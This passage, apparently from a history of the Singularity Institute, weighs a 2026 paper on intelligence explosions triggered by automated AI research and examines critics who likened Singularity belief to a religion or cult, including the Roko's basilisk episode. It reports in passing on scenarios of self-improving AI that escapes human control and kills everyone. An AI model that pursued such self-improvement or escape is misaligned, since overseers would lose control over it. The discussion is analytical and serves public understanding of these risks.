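Hofstadter, who in 2008 had expected to wait centuries, told an interviewer in 2023 that recent AI systems terrified him and that he feared they would soon leave humanity behind. Eric Horvitz's change of view is better documented. He chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. On 28 September 2026, a paper he wrote with 21 others warned governments to prepare for one.

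The others included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). All of them wrote in a personal capacity. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is more modest than Good's, and it is easier to test because it refers to a rate of progress rather than to a machine that far surpasses human intelligence.

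Their argument relies on the fact that AIs can be copied. A few thousand people work on the most advanced systems today. If AI could do their jobs, a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on the computers it already has, and those researchers would help build better AI. Anthropic had reported that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

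That rise is impressive, but it is a company's measurement of its own product, and 26 per cent is far from an explosion. Suppose AI did that share of the work instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed and each task had to wait for the one before. The work would then take 74 per cent as long, so progress would be only about a third faster. Even if AI did 90 per cent of the work, progress could be at most ten times faster. As machines take over more tasks, the speed of progress therefore depends increasingly on the tasks they can't yet do.

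The paper also tries to quantify Allen and Greaves's brake. A Chinese news report by 董, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, describes the method. The central quantity, *r*, is the return on research effort, roughly the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. If AI systems do all the research and *r* is exactly 1, doubling the accumulated research gives software that runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling then takes as long as the last, so growth is steady and exponential.

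Each doubling takes longer than the one before if *r* is below 1, and less time if it is above 1. Studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.2, each doubling of research would take 13 per cent less time than the last, and at 1.9 it would take 46 per cent less. The authors calculate that if returns like these continued after full automation, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

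Good's argument could not establish whether each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement, and these estimates are a serious attempt to answer a similar question. But they come from a period when human researchers also had more computing power every year. If experiments need scarce chips, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* reports that the authors call their evidence preliminary and mixed. They do not say that an explosion is inevitable or has begun.

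Economists have started working on the same problem. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents a model in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and the extra output funds still more research. In the model, these two effects together can outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The complexity brake is still a plausible objection, but people now argue about how strong it is rather than whether the question is sensible.

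*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts disagree about whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off. New data may not resolve this, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is sceptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that some systems can already improve their own ability to modify themselves, but argues that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

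Opinion on the danger is just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, in which three mathematicians put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence for any such risk very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of researchers preferred AI to develop more slowly over the next five years, and the same share preferred it to develop faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. The two surveys may have asked quite different people and questions, so the increase is not a reliable measure of how far opinion has moved.

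Hinton wrote in October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. The institute can fairly claim to have taken the idea seriously when few scientists did. It is harder to credit its research with changing their minds, because researchers became more worried as they watched systems improve, and the companies that built those systems did not use the institute's designs or a theory of Friendly AI.

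Hinton and his co-authors also propose different remedies from the institute's. They want independent inspectors inside AI companies, ways to slow an acceleration, and emergency plans. These are proposals for governments, and none requires the mathematical theory of safe goals that the institute spent years looking for. By then MIRI had lost confidence in much of its technical work. At the end of 2020 it told its supporters that the main research projects it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

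## Critics who called it a religion, and the replies

Several journalists and novelists questioned the motives of Kurzweil's followers, which most of the scientists who doubted his dates did not do. These critics compared the Singularity to a religion, and some called the people who expected it a cult.

The charge that the movement is a religion combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that belief in the Singularity resembles a religious hope, which a critic can show by comparing the two. The second is that people hold the belief because of that hope, for instance because they are afraid to die, which requires evidence about their motives. The third is that the group behaves like a sect, which depends on how its members treat leaders, doubters and awkward subjects. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a biologist may look for a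 cure for cancer because she is terrified of the disease, yet work in an ordinary laboratory that does not behave like a sect.

### A joke that began among believers

Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture, in which Christ will take living believers up to heaven. The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" applies this idea to people who hope to move their minds into computers. Writers usually credit it to Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science-fiction novelist, who did publish a version of it. Shalizi (1999) quoted it as "the Rapture for nerds" in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a delighted review of MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, which came out in Britain in 1998.

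The narrator of the novel has no patience with people who want to leave their bodies behind. *The downloadable boy* (MacLeod, 1999), an extract published in Salon, opens with an argument on an abandoned space station, where she accuses a fat nineteen-year-old of wanting to live in a dream world. Critics who borrow her joke seldom mention the rest of the plot. Sullivan (2005) pointed out to other science-fiction readers, in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, that the nerds in the book turn out to be right. They get their Rapture and stay conscious, but the narrator later wipes them out.

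MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. His friend Charles Stross, another novelist, said in September 2012 that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, but could not remember the original source. Stross was answering readers' questions online with Cory Doctorow (Doctorow and Stross (2012), *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*).

The comparison is older than the novel. In *Singularity-worship*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list on 2 December 1996, Forste (1996) complained that discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list. He was backing up Anders Sandberg, who saw no more real support for the Singularity than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat and wanted to read a well-researched paper if there was one. Both men were regulars on the list who were annoyed with their own side.

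*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), the Observer's cover story on the Extropians, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". In the form-letter thread the next year, Twirlip of Greymist quoted Yudkowsky using the same word: "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

Outsiders picked up the Rapture comparison over the following decade. Red Herring (1999), a magazine about the technology business, opened a review of Hans Moravec's latest book on robots with bumper stickers about driverless cars "in the event of the Rapture". In Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow credited MacLeod with the phrase and called the Singularity "the apocalypse that ends the human race in rapture and joy". In a newspaper interview that Canavan (2008) copied onto his blog in June of that year, Stross used it to criticize other novelists for turning Vinge's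 idea into an excuse for any miracle their plots required. IEEE Spectrum printed it as "the rapture of the geeks" that same month, and the New York Times later repeated MacLeod's version, by which time the joke was being applied to the whole subject, including the parts unrelated to living forever.

Doctorow and Stross called their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, but neither despised the idea of the Singularity. Doctorow said the book showed "measured ambivalence". Stross said he was a sceptic, not a hater, and that being uploaded to an AI heaven tomorrow would be kind of cool.

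Doctorow had explained the resemblance more fully in an earlier article, which the Lifeboat Foundation hosts. He could not decide whether the Singularity was a spiritual belief or a technological one. It had the trappings of a spiritual belief, since people who lived properly would survive until they could shed their flesh and become immortal. He had just described two of Kurzweil's books, one of which was a guide to staying alive until the technology arrived. The comparison fits that book very well, but it fits the institute less well. Religions that promise a Rapture generally offer believers a better outcome than nonbelievers, whereas Yudkowsky's principles required a Singularity for everybody. A good one would benefit even people who had never heard of it, and a bad one would kill everyone, including the institute's donors.

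An enthusiast writing as Singularity Utopia rejected even the resemblance. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) argued that religious people put their faith in supernatural powers, while people who expect the Singularity have confidence in human ones. It added that a cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. The logic is sound, since two things can share a feature and still be of different kinds. However, the same author looked forward to immortality, travel to any planet and free products for all, and expected religion to become redundant. These hopes gave critics strong grounds for seeing a resemblance. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has compared such hopes with ancient texts in much more detail than any of these writers did.

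### Horgan's argument from the brain

John Horgan, the science journalist who spoke at the 2008 Summit, has made the charge more often than anyone else. He first made it at length in an essay for IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 issue on the Singularity. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) still stood by that essay's conclusion that scientists and engineers should help with the world's problems "rather than indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". In a 2009 essay titled "Science Cult", he warned against "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Carl Zimmer, who went to a Singularity conference for Scientific American, quoted that warning, along with Horgan's admission that part of him enjoyed imagining an IQ of 1,000.

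Horgan's case across these pieces comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody can build a superhuman mind, or copy a human mind into a computer, without understanding how brains produce minds.
2. Scientists understand almost nothing about how brains do it, and they keep finding that brains and genes are more complicated than they thought.
3. So nobody will do either of these things in the next few decades.
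4. Intelligent people who expect it anyway are escaping from death and from the world's problems into a fantasy.
5. They should work on the problems instead.

He gave most of his evidence for the second premise in *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 column in Scientific American. Like Myers, he attacked Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome, but he cited the recent record of genetics and medicine. Ten years after President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome, patients had seen few of the benefits Clinton promised. Several drugs aimed at specific features of cancer cells had just failed, and so had a long series of treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

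This is a reasonable but slightly indirect answer to Kurzweil on brain scanning, because a drug can fail because it poisons the patient even if its designers understood the disease. The first premise has a more serious weakness. Understanding the brain is probably necessary for copying a particular person's mind, but engineers might build an intelligent machine another way. Koch and Tononi (2008) shared Horgan's view of how little neuroscientists knew, but wrote in the same issue that they expected people to create consciousness artificially one day.

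In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan, who had called the Singularity escapist and pseudoscientific, asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that if engineers ever build an AI that can do AI research, either the AI will improve itself to a very high level or the process will fizzle out, and the wishes of people who read about it beforehand would not affect the outcome.

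He compared the question to whether there are goblins in your closet. Believing in goblins is childish, he said, but the way to find out whether any are there is to open the door and look.

The reply is correct but limited. Suppose one person in ten would welcome a promise of salvation by machines whether or not machines could deliver it. There would be just as many hopeful people in either case, so meeting some of them is not evidence about what machines can do.

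Believers' motives matter when somebody asks us to rely on their judgement. Horgan thought the New York Times had done this in its long article of June 2010, by implying that readers should take the Singularity seriously because accomplished people did. He replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He had a point, since Kurzweil, according to the Times, intended to bring his dead father back, and a man with that hope is not the best judge of whether it is realistic. But discounting Kurzweil's confidence, even completely, does not give a reader evidence that he is wrong.

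Like their critics, believers made the bad argument that a view could be dismissed because of the motives behind it. Singularity Utopia suggested that science-fiction writers mocked the Singularity because it threatened to outdo their stories. That may be true, but the mockery could still have been fair.

Yudkowsky tried to support his view with evidence. He argued that if human intelligence were close to a natural ceiling, programmers should have found it harder and harder to improve chess programs once these passed the best human players, and they did not. Evolution also got from apes to humans without needing exponentially larger brains. Both examples suggest that nothing special happens at the human level. They are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the chess programs did not redesign themselves but were improved by human programmers and faster chips.

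### The wrong guru

Horgan's usual target was Kurzweil. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008, and by his own account it went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was one of Kurzweil's disciples. In the later interview, he asked how the two differed. Yudkowsky said that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive. He did not expect humans to merge with machines on the way to superintelligence, and he thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than in the forty years after that. He also said it was false that everyone was on course for wonderful times. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many meanings.

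It is harder to explain these opinions as a comfort, because people who want reassurance about death do not usually adopt the theory that a machine may kill them and use their atoms. A critic could answer that religions frighten people as well as console them, or that believing you are saving the world is flattering. Both are possible, but a critic who counts hope, fear and vanity as religious motives could find one behind almost any strong opinion about the future.

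Some people in the institute's circle did hope for a longer life. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky about immortality, he replied that living for more than a few trillion years looked difficult, given what physicists expect to happen to the universe. He said he wanted to live one more day and expected to want the same tomorrow, so by induction he wanted to live forever. He also said he was not religious, and recommended that humanity treat religion as a plain mistake, say "Oops" and move on.

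Horgan and other critics were unlikely to find that answer decisive. More than four in five respondents to the Less Wrong surveys called themselves atheists, but the accusation was that people who had lost one faith had found another. Horgan wrote in 2025, "Singularitarians are too smart to worship God, so they worship tech."

Yudkowsky took Horgan's last point, about neglected problems, more seriously than his point about motives. He agreed that if no intelligence explosion was coming, his institute's work had been for nothing and the money could have bought mosquito nets. But if one was coming, he replied, machines would later kill the children whom the nets had saved from malaria. Which mistake people should worry about depends on how likely each case is, so Horgan's complaint about wasted effort depends on his forecast and is not a separate objection.

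### Zorpette and the convenient dates

Glenn Zorpette, the executive editor of IEEE Spectrum, introduced the 2008 issue with *Waiting for the Rapture*. He wrote about "the creed of the singularitarians", many of whom expected to upload their minds and never face death, illness or bad food again. He admitted that some versions of the idea left out eternal life, but he criticized the version that included it and Kurzweil, its leading spokesman.

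Part of his case is only an appeal to common sense. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now living will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." His position was less hostile than his tone. He thought the brain was a very odd computer and that someone would eventually reproduce its functions, including consciousness, in a machine. But a conscious machine 400 years from now would not help anyone who is afraid of dying, so believers wanted one within about 25 years. He wrote that they were willing to predict fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting".

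This claim can be tested, unlike most of what the critics said about motives. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, had made the same observation and turned it into a rule, the Maes-Garreau law. He named it partly after Pattie Maes, an MIT computer scientist. By Kelly's account, she had collected colleagues' predictions of when people would upload their minds and found that each date fell around when the predictor would turn seventy.

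Predicting a singularity within one's own lifetime is not enough to show wishful thinking. A forty-year-old can expect to live about forty more years, so any shorter forecast falls within that time, whatever the reason for it. If people choose dates so that the singularity will come in time to save them, older people should predict earlier dates. A sixty-year-old would need it within about twenty years, compared with fifty for a thirty-year-old.

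Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published a test of this kind in 2012. The Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year and compared it with the predictor's life expectancy. If the law held, the predicted dates should have clustered around the time the predictors could expect to die.

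The differences showed no such bunching. Instead, Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictors had put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, and that people had been doing so for decades. A date about twenty years away is near enough to interest an audience and far enough off that nobody will soon hold the predictor to it. This is a good reason to distrust such forecasts, but it has little to do with fear of death.

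The study has its own problems. People with ties to the institute wrote it, and people who publish forecasts are not a random sample of those who hold opinions. AI Impacts later found a mistake in the analysis, which the institute's online newsletter now mentions. The mistake undermines a different conclusion, that experts and amateurs gave much the same dates. AI Impacts separately judged that the Maes-Garreau law probably does not hold for predictions of human-level AI.

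Zorpette could still be right about the people he had in mind, because he was writing about eternal life and the predictions in the study were about AI. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 97 in the year he gives for the Singularity, but he has long argued that medicine will start to extend people's lives well before then, and his health advice is meant to keep readers alive until it does. His case fits Zorpette's description. The rest of the field did not necessarily choose its dates in the same way, and the Less Wrong survey of 2011 suggests that its respondents did not.

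### Lanier's church of robotics

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who was then working at Microsoft, published "The First Church of Robotics" in the New York Times in August 2010. The institute later quoted it in its strategic plan. Lanier wanted to know how belief in the Singularity affected the people who designed other people's technology, and was less interested than Horgan or Zorpette in whether the predictions were true.

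He argued that engineers were building a new religion without noticing. When they describe a program as if it were a person, they invite the public to lower its standards. Someone who trusts a program to recommend films, for example, may gradually adjust their taste to fit the recommendations, and then credit the program with understanding them. He thought the Singularity took this habit to its conclusion. He suggested that, just as a Christian who expects the Rapture soon may see little point in fixing the problems of this world, an engineer who expects the Singularity soon may stop designing machines to serve people and start preparing for it instead.

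Lanier gave Singularity University as his example of a church. He summarised its message as a story in which the Internet suddenly comes alive as a superintelligence and takes over the world before anybody notices. This is unfair to Kurzweil, the university's co-founder, who expected people and machines to merge gradually. Vinge had suggested something similar to Lanier's story in 1993, that large computer networks might one day "wake up", but only as one of several possibilities. Lanier left out the institute's fear of a badly designed goal.

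His warning about engineers is plausible, but he gave no example of a product that was worse because its designers expected the Singularity. The institute's staff would have agreed that beliefs about the future can make designers careless, but their own beliefs led them to conclude that designers should take far more care.

Such polemics are good evidence of the Singularity's reputation. Between 2008 and 2010, readers of a leading engineering magazine and of the New York Times were told that the Singularity was something like a faith, and many of them probably learned nothing else about it. Polemics can also be good evidence of what the writer saw in person, as when Lanier described the technologists he had worked among for decades. They are poor evidence of why people believed in the Singularity, because none of the three critics asked a reasonable number of believers. They are also unreliable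 about who believed what, as Horgan learned on camera.

### Did they behave like a sect?

Members had worried about their own behaviour since the 1990s. In the thread of December 1996, one critic wrote that the Singularity had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky, then seventeen, denied both. He said his views came from meeting minds better than his own, not "from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He had learned from reading Hofstadter how hard it is to follow someone cleverer. He inferred that nobody could say anything useful about a world with superhuman minds, so people should concentrate on the practical work of creating them.

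The rest of his message did not help his case. He told the list that he had looked into the Beyond, that every argument against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind", and that "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong". No objection can persuade a person who treats every objection as proof of the objector's limits, and nobody else in the dispute came as close to claiming a revelation. But he was a teenager with no followers, people on the list argued back, and he promised to stay and read their replies.

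Three days later Sandberg returned to the danger of passivity. One member had said that the Singularity was one of the most powerful motivators he knew, because a single person might make the difference between friendly and hostile machines. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would react the opposite way, because that much responsibility is frightening.

Yudkowsky conceded this point the following August in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997), where he told the list about a professor who had liked one of his essays on the Singularity. The professor was working on more efficient chickens, and after reading the essay he wondered aloud whether to retire, since superhuman minds would make all his work obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by pointing out that better chickens would feed more people and so bring the Singularity closer. He admitted that he did not understand what had happened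 and asked how to present the idea so that it would not happen again.

At the end of 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about how groups go wrong, including "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult". He argued that people naturally divide the world into insiders and outsiders, admire their leaders too much and punish doubt, and that having a good cause does not protect them from this. He said a group has to resist these habits constantly, as a refrigerator has to keep running to stay cold.

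Another of Yudkowsky's essays described what he called evaporative cooling. When something embarrasses a group, the least convinced members leave first, as the fastest molecules escape first from a cup of hot tea. Suppose a group has ten members, who are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 per cent sure of its doctrine. Their average is 55 per cent. If the three least certain leave, the average rises to 70 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. Those who remain then hear fewer doubts, and may become more certain still. Yudkowsky therefore advised groups to tolerate dissenters. In "Cultish Countercultishness" he warned of an opposite mistake, in which clever people are so afraid of joining a cult that they cannot bring themselves to agree with anyone.

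In July 2010 a Less Wrong user called Roko suggested that a future Friendly AI might punish people who had known how much good it could do but had not given all they could to bring it about sooner. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so reading the post seemed to put the reader at risk. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. The ban made "Roko's basilisk" famous, and journalists presented it as the story of a sect terrified of its own god. A few readers really had been frightened, but many others thought the idea made no sense, since an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before it was built. Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed the argument as Roko put it, and that he had been angry that someone would publish an idea they themselves thought could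 harm whoever read it. He accepted that the ban had been a mistake. His explanation is believable, but a leader who forbids an argument because it is dangerous to think about is behaving as the critics said he would, and even people who had never heard of Friendly AI could see that.

The most openly zealous group was outside the institute. Singularity Utopia wrote for Singularity-2045, a website intended to make the Singularity happen sooner by raising awareness of it. A Facebook group of nearly the same name treated 2045 as a deadline and asked its members to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier.

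People in the institute's own circle found this embarrassing. One called it very religious behaviour and was troubled that Aubrey de Grey and Michael Anissimov were among the group's administrators, though they might have joined only for publicity and been given the title without asking for it. Another was more bothered by people who regarded the Singularity as their retirement plan, a worry much like the one Sandberg had raised in 1996.

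### Horgan changes his tone

In his 2010 column, Horgan called the Summit a "revival meeting for the faithful" and wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or repeated them to sell books and health supplements. He was partly joking. At the 2008 Summit, he had told the audience that he once became a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip, and that it was a bummer. He remembers being the token sceptic at that event, although Zorpette was also on the programme.

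By October 2025 Horgan no longer found the cult funny, and he gave two reasons, ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT had surprised him, and he accepted that such systems were changing society and would not go away. Trump had loosened the rules on AI while some of the richest men in the world gathered around him. Horgan named Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, all of whom he thought believed in some version of the Singularity. He drew on *More Everything Forever*, in which the science writer Adam Becker argues that such men want endless growth in territory and lifespan as well as money.

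Horgan defended his old argument by saying that nobody had worked out how brains make minds, and that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. He was too gloomy about cancer, because since 2011 drugs that release the brakes on the immune system have kept some patients with advanced skin cancer alive for ten years or more. And if nobody yet understands how brains make minds, ChatGPT is evidence against his first premise, because its makers built it without that understanding.

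Horgan's newer complaints are about power. AI companies use a great deal of energy and water, their products replace workers and help governments watch people, and armies are already using AI in war. When asked about climate change, Altman said it would not be very difficult to deal with once there was a really powerful superintelligence. All of these complaints would be just as serious if the industry had no interest in eternal life.

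The word "cult" makes it harder to see who is on which side. Horgan counted Thiel among the believers in the same autumn that Thiel was citing Yudkowsky as an example of the Antichrist.

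## What scholars of religion found

Several academics compared the Singularity to a religion to find out where the idea came from and what people got out of it. Most of them did not treat "religious" as an insult, whereas Horgan and Zorpette had made the comparison to attack the Singularity. The academics read the books closely and cited them, so readers can check their work. But they wrote mostly about Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and much less about the institute.

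### Ancient apocalypses and popular robotics

Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, did the most detailed work. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, described three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci (2010), in *Apocalyptic AI*, a book on the same theme, added a fourth. Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, quotes the longer list, which comes to this:

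1. The world is divided in two, as between good and evil.
2. People feel alienated, which makes the division worse.
3. A radically transcendent new world will replace this one and end the division.
4. The people who live there will need purified bodies.

Geraci's ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and three Jewish texts (1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch). An unknown writer composed 4 Ezra soon after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. In the text, Ezra asks an angel why God lets the wicked prosper, and the angel answers that the present age is nearly over. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise with bodies that could not decay.

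Geraci's modern sources were mainly four books, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He found the same pattern in them, except that the division is between mind and body instead of good and evil. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They expect people to copy their minds into machines and live on in a virtual world, where they might recreate the dead. In Moravec's history of the future, robots first give humans a life of ease, and then minds leave their bodies and spread through the universe. Geraci compared these two stages with Revelation, in which Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God makes a new heaven and a new earth.

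The parallels are close, and the two-stage history is especially striking because nothing about computers requires it. But each modern version lacks something in the ancient one. In Revelation, God destroys what is wicked, while in Moravec's books evolution leaves behind a body that is only inconvenient. Geraci also acknowledged that the modern writers differ. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

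A larger problem is that Geraci had no control group. Anyone who writes hopefully about the future is likely to be unhappy with the present and to describe a better world. To show that Kurzweil's books are unusually close to Revelation, Geraci would have had to apply the same test to ordinary hopeful books about the future.

His evidence also has little to do with the institute, so applying his conclusions to it is the reader's own inference. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) discussed Kurzweil's Singularity University at length but left out the institute and cited nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

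### What the readers believed

Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, to find out how far ideas about uploading and eternal life had spread. If belief in uploading had driven robotics research anywhere, it should have done so there. But many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older staff had read Moravec's first book on the subject and quite a few students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that Western robotics research mostly did not depend on these promises, and could not depend on them.

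He also surveyed robotics hobbyists through robots.net and other websites, and 30 per cent of respondents had read at least one of the books he classed as Apocalyptic AI. The books had an audience, at least among people willing to answer a survey about them, but the figure doesn't show how many readers wanted to upload their minds or thought anybody ever would. The Less Wrong surveys came closer to measuring belief, because they asked respondents what they expected and whether they had signed up for cryonics.

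The books reached powerful people. Kurzweil testified to the US Congress in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology, and a later congressional report discussed the Singularity. Geraci wrote that advocacy by Kurzweil and others had led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. That may give Kurzweil too much credit, since many chemists and companies with no interest in immortality also wanted the money.

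The most interesting evidence that religion shapes ideas about robots comes from Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. Shinto priests held ceremonies when factories brought in their first industrial robots, and in 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist statue. Geraci argued that this background helped the Japanese to welcome robots as companions, while Western writers, whose tradition had long contrasted the body with the soul, dreamed of escaping from their bodies. His explanation is plausible, and comparing countries is a better way to test religion's influence than studying more of Kurzweil's writing. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci wrote that scholars needed considerably more data.

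### Kurzweil and the popular Rapture

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, thought that modern Christian bestsellers might be a better comparison than ancient texts. He chose three authors popular with American evangelicals. Hal Lindsey is the closest to Kurzweil. His 1970 book, written with Carole Carlson, treats the Bible as a timetable for the end of the world.

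Lindsey expected Christ to take believers up into the air without warning and give them new bodies that would never age or hurt. Seven years of chaos would follow, then a thousand years of peace, and finally a new universe. He suggested that it could all happen within a generation, or about forty years, of the founding of Israel in 1948. Kurzweil also described the future in stages that end with the transformation of the cosmos, and in 2005 he put the Singularity about forty years away. Cole-Turner found the two outlooks profoundly different in important ways but alike in these respects.

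Both forecasts include dates, so people can check them. Lindsey's forty years ended in 1988. He based his forecast on a verse in Matthew, so a Christian who disagreed with him would have had to argue about what the verse meant. Kurzweil's date is still in the future, but he based it on measurements of computer hardware, which other people can repeat and dispute.

Cole-Turner also discusses Rick Warren, a pastor whose *The Purpose Driven Life* sold more than 30 million copies. Warren told each of his readers, "You are a work in progress," and Bostrom used almost the same words about human nature. The similar wording can mislead, because the two men disagree most on this point. Warren meant that God would improve his readers' characters, and he warned them that wanting to be a god was Satan's oldest temptation, while Bostrom meant that people might use technology to change their own nature.

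Cole-Turner suggested two explanations for the larger resemblance. Centuries of Christianity may have left Western culture permanently discontented with the present, so that even atheists expect a transformation. Or the enthusiasts may be inventing a new religion, which has to resemble the one it hopes to replace, and only in that case would Kurzweil's readers be believers in a religion.

### Four ways to define a religion

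Tirosh-Samuelson, a professor of modern Judaism at Arizona State University, acknowledged in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012) that whether transhumanism is a religion depends on the definition of religion. She wrote about transhumanism as a whole and treated Kurzweil as its leading visionary. Scholars in this debate used four main definitions, and the institute's circle meets some but not others.

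By religion, most people probably mean belief in the supernatural, and neither the transhumanists nor the institute fits that definition well. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, reported a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human effort and not from divine intervention. Two thirds were atheists, agnostics or other nonbelievers, while the rest had some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8 per cent who were Christians. In his *Principles*, Yudkowsky required the Singularity to be a natural event.

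The machine the institute feared would run on chips and obey the laws of physics, and careless programmers could give it the wrong goals. Few believers talk about God in that way. A critic might still answer that a superintelligent machine would be a god in all but name, and Kurzweil has played with the idea himself. When a film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet," according to Fisher and Severini.

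**Social function.** Some scholars ask what a set of beliefs does for people instead of what it is about. Geraci used the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Chidester also wrote of "authentic fakes", which are fraudulent as religions but still function as religions by giving people a community, a purpose and a sense of transcendence. Geraci considered Apocalyptic AI a clear example. Tirosh-Samuelson likewise concluded that transhumanism "functions as a religion", because it has authoritative texts and leaders, a vision of how history will end, and followers who want to recruit others.

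By this definition the institute and Less Wrong were at least partly religious, because they gave people friends, a reading list and a reason to think their work mattered enormously. But so do many other things. Chidester applied his ideas to baseball and Coca-Cola, and the definition would fit a committed environmentalist or trade unionist as easily. A functional definition can explain why people enjoyed belonging to the group, but it does not help to decide whether their forecasts were sensible.

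The family resemblance approach counts something as a religion if it shares enough features with the standard examples, though no single feature is essential. Tirosh-Samuelson's list of these features, taken from a reference work, includes supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, ritual, a moral code, religious experience, prayer, and a complete worldview with a way of life and a group to promote it.

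She then said that even a superficial look shows that transhumanism shares several features with religion, and named the pursuit of perfection, the wish to end poverty and disease, a belief in progress and a concern with transcendence. Hardly any of these are on the list she had just given, and some are not specific to religion. Government health departments also try to end disease, and most governments believe in progress.

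The institute does poorly on the original list. Its members had no gods, no prayers and nothing they officially called sacred, though they did have a social group, strong moral views and a large body of writing about how to think and live. The evidence of ritual is stronger than critics in 2008 could have known. Tirosh-Samuelson predicted that transhumanists would eventually develop their own rituals, but Less Wrong readers in New York had already held a solstice celebration in December 2011, with songs and readings, that was a ritual by any ordinary standard.

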